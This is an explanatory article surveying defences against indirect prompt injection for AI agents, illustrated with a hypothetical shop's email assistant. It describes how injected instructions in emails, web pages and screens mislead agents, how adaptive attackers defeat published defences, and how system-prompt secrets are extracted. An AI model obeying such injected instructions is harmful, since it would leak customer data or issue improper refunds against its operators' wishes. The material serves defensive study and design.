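| Help articles | Yes, before publication | Writer, reviewer and hash |
| Courier's web page | Only as a saved copy, which may go out of date | Address, date and hash of the copy |
| Notes in the assistant's memory | Only if a person approves each note before the assistant can use it | Which conversation produced the note |
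| Search results and error messages | No | Which service returns them |
| Customers' emails | No | The mailbox and its limits |

The shop can move some texts up the table. It could save a copy of the courier's delivery rules once a month and have somebody approve it, though the assistant may then quote outdated rules for a while. It could also turn off the assistant's memory and lose little, since the order records already hold most of what the assistant needs.

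The assistant has to keep reading customers' emails because its job is to answer them. The employee could read each email first, but then she might as well answer it herself. The bill of materials entry for future emails therefore has no hash and no reviewer. It can record that anyone may write to the mailbox, how long a message may be, and which tools the assistant may use after reading one.

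## Making a model less likely to obey injected instructions

The shop can't approve emails before they arrive, so it also wants a model that rarely acts on instructions in them. A company that uses a supplier's model can mark untrusted text before the model reads it, or screen the text with a second model. The supplier can train the model to rank its sources of instructions, or to expect instructions and data in separate channels. These methods make successful injections rarer, but none offers the guarantee that parameterised queries provide against SQL injection.

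### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, changes untrusted text so that its origin stays visible to the model. In the instructions, the developer explains the change and tells the model not to obey any text marked this way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*.

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the email.
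- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so "My kettle arrived broken" becomes "My^kettle^arrived^broken".
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole email in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The test used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50% and 60% of these attacks succeeded, and a plain warning in the developer's instructions barely helped. Delimiters roughly halved the success rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising and 8% for question answering, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8% respectively.

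Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse on its tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well. Base64 also makes text a third longer, which adds cost and delay.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the delimiter can put it in an email. For datamarking, they suggest using a new random marker for each request. If the marker has five characters drawn from a set of 60, an attacker has a 1 in 778 million chance of guessing it. But the model may still obey instructions in the email even when every marker is in place.

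Hines and colleagues write that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters, and attributes its effect mainly to breaking up the words that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to recognise them. If that is right, the defence works more by obscuring the attacker's words than by getting the model to respect a boundary. The Gemini researchers also expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

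### Training a ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

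The researchers made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, it learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. To produce realistic injections, they rewarded another model for writing text into search results that misled the first model.

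Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The training worked much better than stating the ranking in the system message. However, the trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

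All tool results share one rank, so the shop's help articles rank no higher than its customers' emails. A ranking with more levels might separate them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, while earlier published methods used three or four.

The ranking also depends on the surrounding software labeling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. A developer can give untrusted text such a label by accident, for example by copying the sample prompts in Hines and colleagues' paper, which put the untrusted document inside the system message. A model trained on the ranking would then give a customer's email the highest rank. Wallace and colleagues recommend putting only the task in the system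 message and supplying outside text separately.

Buyers can't assume that a model will follow even the instructions at the top of the ranking. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a secret code and a system message ordering them to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then posed as the user and got the code from 296 of them at least once. The other 67 didn't necessarily resist, because 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17. These were direct injections, so the result doesn't show how often models obey instructions hidden in emails.

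### Training on separate channels

*StruQ* (2024) changes both the software and the model. The software puts the instruction and the data into a fixed format with reserved markers, and removes any copies of these markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge them. Developers then train the model on examples in this format, including some where the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

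*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the format but trains on pairs of answers. Suppose the instruction is "summarise this email" and somebody has added "what is the capital of France?" to the email. The good answer is a summary, and the bad answer is "Paris". A program can build the training set by joining existing instructions and texts, without human labelling. Training then minimises

−log σ( β [ log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )

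P is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and P₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to differences. The quantity falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so the model learns both what to say and what to avoid.

According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both methods reduced the success of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, and SecAlign did the same for attacks generated by a standard optimisation program. *StruQ* reports little loss of usefulness. Neither method slows the model down much, but any document the assistant is supposed to follow, such as the label printer's setup guide, has to go in the instruction channel.

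### Screening text with a classifier

An injection classifier is a model, usually small, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. Its developers train it on harmless texts and known attacks. The software runs it on each retrieved text and withholds anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also withholds more harmless texts.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good classifier. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails, ten of them attacks, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. It flags nine attacks and about 100 honest emails. An employee who reviews the flagged emails and finds about eleven honest ones for each attack may stop reading carefully.

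MELON, a related defence, checks the model's behaviour instead of the text's wording. It runs the model once as usual and again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the retrieved text. If both runs produce the same tool call, the retrieved text probably caused it. This roughly doubles the computation.

| Method | Usefulness | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
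| Datamarking | No measured loss on four benchmarks | Slight, from the added markers | None, because it blocks nothing |
| Encoding | Large loss with weaker models | Text at least a third longer | None, but decoding mistakes |
| Ranked sources | Little measured loss in general ability | None once trained | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks |
| Separate channels | Can't follow instructions in documents | Almost none once trained | Legitimate instructions in data ignored |
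| Classifier | Fails tasks that need the withheld text | One extra model run for each text | Honest messages held back |

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for these defences. In the version that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe, an agent works in four simulated settings: an office with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. There are 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives

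40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

The injected text always sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email body. When the agent finishes, deterministic checks of the mailbox or bank account show what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark reports the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. Readers need the score without an attack to interpret the attack success rate. In 2024, more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones attempted the attacker's task and failed. The current version has more than 900 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the benchmark also gives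 the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can achieve it.

The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of tasks when they were not under attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector reduced the attack success rate to 8%. But these attacks were generic, and Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops a given attack.

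### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in a fixed set were written without the new defence in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and uses the result of each attempt to revise the next. Hines and colleagues cut the attack success rate below 5% by putting a few sample attacks in the developer's instructions, but they distrusted the result because the samples resembled the attacks in their fixed test set.

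In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, choosing the kind of attack most likely to beat each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could and checked the successful attacks by hand. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules.

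In the AgentDojo tests, an automated search could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The attempts column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
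| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent could do only about half as much of its work with it. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harm usefulness, but in their own figures PromptGuard, which stopped very few attacks, reduced it by only two percentage points.

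The training methods did no better. The automated attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tried. Against Meta SecAlign, a large model trained with a later version of the SecAlign method, the success rate rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% with the adaptive one. Fixed tests can also be misleading for a model without any added defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

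The spotlighting result is narrower than it appears in the table. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking text with delimiters, the version its inventors advise against, and don't report separate results for datamarking or encoding.

They also gave their attackers a lot of information. The search had access to the agent's output and, for the classifiers, the confidence score. A customer writing to the shop sees only the reply and any refund, but she could rent the same model, install the same classifier and practise on them before emailing the shop.

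More than 500 people took part in a parallel competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Individual attempts often failed. Participants beat one challenge against GPT-5 Mini even though only about 0.2% of their submissions worked.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Those designs restrict what the text can influence instead of trying to make the model ignore it.

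### Testing the shop's own assistant

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, caution against directly comparing published results for defences that work at different layers. The shop's prompts and tools also differ from those in any benchmark, so the shop needs to run its own test.

1. Build a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox, invented orders and a payment service that moves no money.
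2. Run ordinary tasks with and without each defence. Count the tasks that fail, the honest emails held back and the extra seconds.
3. Take the forbidden outcomes from the map, such as a refund on someone else's order, and write a deterministic check for each.
4. Run a fixed set of attacks after every change to the model, the instructions or the classifier. A failure shows that something is wrong, but a pass doesn't show that the assistant is safe.
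5. Give skilled testers a full description of the defences and let them revise their attempts. Record how many attempts they made as well as how many succeeded.

Finding no successful attacks in ten attempts by someone who didn't know about the classifier is much weaker evidence than finding none in a thousand attempts by someone who did.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The largest public measurement of how often prompt injections succeed comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 models, mostly from 2025, in 41 scenarios that covered tools, coding and computer use. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%)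 and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could test a text first and submit it for judging only if the result looked promising. Of the 67,634 texts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. To count as a success in most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, although the shop would still lose money on an improper refund that the assistant mentioned in its summary.

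Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because participants saw the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Those advantages are real, but a skilled attacker may well exceed the average, since it includes beginners and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Gray Swan has continued the competition, with its latest listed round in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

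Willison (2026) discusses two smaller tests of newer models in which no attack succeeded. In one, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract a secret by emailing his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In the other, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in a mode where a second model reviews actions before they run. The testers withheld their 72 scenarios from Anthropic.

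| Test | Setting | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | 13 models; tools, coding and computer use | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Irarrázaval's challenge | Email assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6,000 | 0 |
| Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 720 | 0 |

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 0.4% for 720 attempts and 0.05% for 6,000. The Trajectory Labs figure covers the model and the action check together, so it doesn't show how often the model alone would obey an injection.

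Suppliers also publish claims about injection resistance in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic cited the Opus 5 system card when he called Opus 5 the company's least injectable model yet. Before relying on such a claim, a buyer should check the card to see how many attacks were attempted, whether the attackers adapted and which other defences were switched on.

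In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate against Claude Code with Opus 5 in the same mode. The agent ran downloaded code without noticing what else that code would load. As Willison acknowledges, this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed instructions from the attacker's website. A test that counts only obeyed instructions would miss this attack, even though the user's machine would be compromised.

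### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a hundred attempts at 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^100, the 63% mentioned earlier. At 0.1%, it is about 10%. The table includes the highest and lowest rates from the competition.

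| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model obeys injected instructions a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to create a new account for each attempt, but not for one who can send emails automatically.

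Real attempts aren't independent, partly because success rates differ between tasks. Suppose a model always obeys injected instructions in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. The average attack success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of any success, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak succeeds on the first attempt.

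Attackers also reuse strategies that work, and Dziemian and colleagues found some that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models. Somebody may therefore develop an attack against another company's assistant, and the shop would see none of the failed attempts, only the first email that succeeds. Across the whole competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

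The shop can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many emails the assistant handles from one sender and by pausing the assistant when a check catches a forbidden action, but neither measure helps if the first email works.

### When a low rate is enough

The case for relying on these defences is that attacks have become much harder. In 2024, a generic attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against the best agents nearly a quarter of the time. In some recent tests, no attack succeeded in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but Willison, a long-standing sceptic, thinks the suppliers' training appears effective.

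The opposing argument is that an attacker can choose what to try and needs to succeed only once. Willison writes that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The adaptive tests support him, because they broke defences that had looked nearly perfect.

Each argument is right for different uses. A low success rate for attacks is enough when ordinary code caps the total loss and somebody will notice and correct the mistake. The shop could let the assistant sort emails into folders, draft replies for the employee to check, or issue small refunds. If outsiders make 200 attempts a month, 0.5% succeed, and each refund is £20, the shop loses £20 a month on average. But a successful attacker will send the same email again, so the shop also needs a daily limit.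 A £200 limit caps the day's loss at £200, however persuasive the email is.

A low success rate for attacks isn't enough when one success can cause permanent or unlimited harm, such as sending out the customer list, changing the account that receives the shop's income or publishing a software release. The shop's assistant can look up any customer's address while it answers a stranger's email. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would give that stranger a 63% chance of getting an address, and the shop couldn't undo the disclosure.

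## Restricting what untrusted text can influence

The shop can prevent that disclosure by blocking the assistant from looking up anyone else's address while a stranger's email is in its context. David C recommends a more general rule, that when a language model processes text from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". He credits the rule to an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. He suggests estimating the damage from ignoring it by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

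A customer who logs in to the shop's website can see her own orders and request a refund. Under the rule, the assistant can do only these two things while her email is in the context, and the shop's own code or the employee decides whether to pay the refund. When the email comes from an unknown address, the assistant can access only the public help articles. If emails from two customers share a context, the assistant keeps only the privileges both customers have, so it can't open either customer's orders. The software therefore has to start a fresh context for each email.

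### Biba's integrity levels

The idea dates from the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba of MITRE modelled how to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data in military computers. His model gives every program and file an integrity level. The strict form of the model bars a program from reading anything below its own level or changing anything above it, which rules out an assistant whose job is to read strangers' emails.

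Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, under which a program may read anything but loses privileges by doing so:

new level = min(program's current level, level of the data it reads)

Suppose the payment system is at level 3, the help articles at level 2 and customers' emails at level 1. The assistant starts at level 3 and drops to level 1 when it reads an email. It can no longer pay refunds or edit help articles, and nothing it reads later raises its level.

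This is close to the rule that David C quotes, but a single scale is too crude for the shop. It would put two customers, Ana and Ben, at level 1, although Ana has authority over her own order but not Ben's.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can also restrict whole sessions without assigning levels to anything. Willison's lethal trifecta suggests the simplest restriction: if an agent reads strangers' text and can see private data, give it no way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and also covers harmful actions such as an improper refund. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

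- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The shop's assistant has all three. The shop can't limit it to trustworthy senders, because any customer may write. Without access to orders and payments, the assistant could only answer general questions. The remaining option is to let it read emails and orders and prepare replies and refunds, which the employee then sends. This is safer, but the employee's part takes up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

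An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session also helps, but only if the software carries nothing over, because even a summary of a stranger's email is still partly the stranger's text.

The rule works only if the developer counts payment systems as sensitive, as well as personal data. Otherwise, the developer might allow an agent to read strangers' emails and pay refunds, since neither requires a customer's address. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

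### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking works on single values instead of whole sessions. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything computed from that data inherits the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that record who could have written a value and who may read it. When a program combines values x and y, the labels combine as follows:

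writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When a program combines two values, the possible writers of the result include everyone who could have written either value, because any of them could have affected it. Only readers permitted to see both values may see the result.

Suppose Ana's email causes the assistant to draft a reply containing Ben's address. Ana and the staff may read her email, and Ben and the staff may read his order record, so only the staff may read the draft, which draws on both. The software refuses to send it to Ana, without needing to recognise her email as an attack.

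The software allows a consequential tool call, such as issuing a refund, only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context.

Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a language model's output, information-flow tracking assumes that all of them did. This is safe but very restrictive, because once the model reads a single email from a stranger, every later tool call is labeled as influenced by that stranger.

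When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and tested it on AgentDojo, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks, even with no attack under way. To complete more tasks with these checks in place, the software has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### The two-model pattern

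Willison proposed a way to do this in 2023. One model plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads untrusted text but has no tools. He called them the privileged and the quarantined model, though "planner" and "reader" are easier to follow here. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how ordinary software connects the two. In the shop it would work like this:

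1. The planner receives the employee's request and asks for the first email.
2. The software fetches the email, stores it under the name `$EMAIL` and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the order number in `$EMAIL`.
4. The reader sees the email and answers. The software stores the answer as `$NUMBER`, again without showing it to the planner.
5. The planner requests an order lookup for `$NUMBER`, and the software fills in the actual number as it makes the call.

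An instruction in the email can mislead the reader, but the reader can't act on it, and the planner never receives it. The design still relies on the employee's request being trustworthy. If she pastes a customer's message into the request, the planner will read it.

Hidden text can still cause harm through stored values. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), untrusted content can affect a run with a fixed plan only through the values the plan computes with, such as the order number in a refund.

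### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds labels and policies to the two-model pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its four parts:

- The planner turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before anything untrusted arrives.
- The quarantined reader extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it.
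- The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's tickets because holding one doesn't by itself grant access.
- Policies are short pieces of ordinary code. Before each tool call, the relevant policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

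For the shop's emails, the planner might write this program, slightly simplified:

```
for email in unread_emails():
    number = reader("Which order is this about?", email, eight_digits)
    reason = reader("Why is it coming back?", email, five_reasons)
    order = find_order(number)
    if reason == "arrived broken" and order.age_in_days <= 30:
        pay_refund(order.number, order.amount_paid)
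        send_reply(email.sender, refund_confirmation)
    else:
        pass_to_employee(email)
```

Suppose an email contains an instruction to refund every order from the past month. The interpreter runs only the planner's program, so the email can't add another refund. The reader can return only an eight-digit number and one of five reasons. The program pays at most one refund for that email and takes the amount from the order record.

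The email can still supply a false reason. The reader may return "arrived broken" because of an injected instruction or because the customer lied, and the program pays in both cases. No label can show whether a kettle is broken, and a human employee couldn't tell from the same email either.

The email can also supply the number of somebody else's order, which the program will refund unless a policy prevents it. The shop might add a policy that forbids `pay_refund` whenever an argument depends on a customer's email, but this would block every refund. The program finds each order using a number from an email, so the order and its amount inherit the email's label.

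The policy has to follow the authority recorded on the shop's map, so it allows the refund if the email's authenticated sender matches the customer named in the order record, and denies it otherwise. Someone who understands the shop has to write this rule, because CaMeL can enforce it but can't derive it.

The fixed confirmation message also matters because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply can use it to hide any sensitive data the model has seen, for example in invisible characters. If the shop wants the reader to write replies, it should give the reader only that customer's email and order.

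### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. By then the assistant may have sent half of its replies. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before it starts. They translate the program into a diagram of its possible states and look for policy violations with a model checker, a tool that searches every path through the diagram.

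This allows rules about the order of events. The shop could require that the assistant never drops an email without dealing with it:

AG(email_read → AF(replied ∨ passed_to_employee))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The program above satisfies the rule. If the planner had left out the last two lines, the checker would have returned a path on which an email gets no response, and the planner could have used that path to repair the program.

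The checker doesn't have the values the program will handle, so CaMeL still has to compare each sender with the order. The checker also treats the number of times a loop runs as unknown, so it can reject some safe programs.

### FIDES

In Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, the planner chooses one action at a time and doesn't need a complete program in advance. The software hides any result that would lower the trust level of the planner's context.

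1. When a tool returns data, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. Trusted fields stay visible, and a variable name replaces each untrusted one.
2. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a reader without tools answer a question about it.
3. The planner can also open a variable. Its contents then enter the context, and the context takes on their label.
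4. Before every tool call, the software checks the labels of the decision and of each argument against a policy.

The planner can specify the form of the reader's answer, and the label records that form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, whereas free text can carry a new instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner see whether an email asks for a refund and act on the answer, which limits the email's influence on that decision to one bit. Each additional question gives the email's writer more influence, so the shop would also want to limit how many the planner asks.

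On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
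| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completes about 82% of tasks and FIDES about 52%, averaged across settings and weighted by the number of tasks in each. A stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better.

The zero excludes three attacks against FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic checks counted as successful. Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them. They discounted, among other cases, attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. A shop that cares about false statements in its replies would count some of those as successes.

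The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real shop has no list of the attacks it will face. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer who labels the delivery note as the shop's own text would lose the protection for that field. The test also left out the restricted answer formats, so it provides little evidence of how well those work.

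FIDES's formal guarantee against leaks covers only data that flows directly into a tool call. An outsider who can see which calls the agent makes may still learn something from its choices, such as whether a refund went through. FIDES also treats the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted, and it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes by the agent. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password without breaking any policy, but it had judged by the amount alone and never opened the hidden description.

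### Patterns for narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any consequential action. Their six patterns include the two-model pattern and CaMeL's approach, which they call code-then-execute. The third column shows what a hostile customer could still do if the shop used each pattern.

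| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks one of a few fixed responses and never sees the result | Trigger the wrong response from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change the details of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools sorts each email into a category, and code handles the categories | Put itself in the wrong category |
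| Two models | The planner works with names for values it can't see | Supply false values or a misleading draft |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes the whole program first | Supply false values and so choose between branches |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Affect the lookup that came before |

The patterns differ in how much one email can affect the others. With plan-then-execute, a single model may still read the whole mailbox while it fills in the details, so Ana's email could alter the reply to Ben. Map-reduce prevents this because each model reads only one email. It also suits the shop's first task of the day, separating returns from delivery questions and complaints.

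### When retrieved text has to decide the next step

The main objection to these designs is that many useful tasks can't be planned in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that discovers a missing component halfway through a job. An agent with a fixed plan has to stop, although the error message may show what to do. For a debugging task, the developer can't write a complete policy beforehand either, because nobody knows which files the agent will need to read or change.

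They also argue that published tests hide the problem, because by their count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its policy. Costa and colleagues use a broader category, which covers any task where the agent has to see a result before choosing its next action. Their percentages for the four settings work out at 20 of the 97 tasks, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Many of those banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES deliberately blocks.

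The label printer's setup guide raises the same difficulty, because a planner that can't see the guide doesn't know the steps.

One response is to plan for more possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

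The extra branches give an attacker more options. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering: the attacker adds nothing to the program, but deceives the reader into taking a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose. A false return reason does the same in the shop. CaMeL's policies are little help on a screen, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

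Another approach is to let a person vouch for the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. When Prudentia's planner needs to read an untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse it, and the software then treats the text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The planner also has access to the policies, so it can look for a way to complete the work without involving the user.

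Kolluri and colleagues also question the usual way of measuring how much defenses reduce task completion. They cite losses of up to 30% in completed tasks for FIDES and CaMeL, but point out that those comparisons let the unprotected agent act without asking anyone. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. When the unprotected agent must also ask, it completes only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help using OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

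This comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise approve every refund by hand, but less relevant to one willing to let the assistant pay small refunds unsupervised. Prudentia's security also depends on the user. Its evaluation assumes that users reject injected actions, but a user who endorses a hostile email without reading it carefully removes the protection for everything that follows.

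*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan but restricts where sensitive values can come from. Before the task starts, a model given only trusted input chooses a rule for each sensitive value in a tool call. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in a protected record. Ordinary code checks that the values follow their rules before every call that changes something.

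On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of tasks when not under attack, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, a defence that checks actions against a path predicted from the request, it completed 18.3% of tasks.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches a detail protected by one of these origin rules. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the check ignores wording. But the proof covers only where a value came from, not whether it is the right value. If Ana emails the shop for a refund and gives Ben's order number, a rule that accepts any order in the shop's protected records would let the refund through. The shop would still have to check that the order belongs to the sender.

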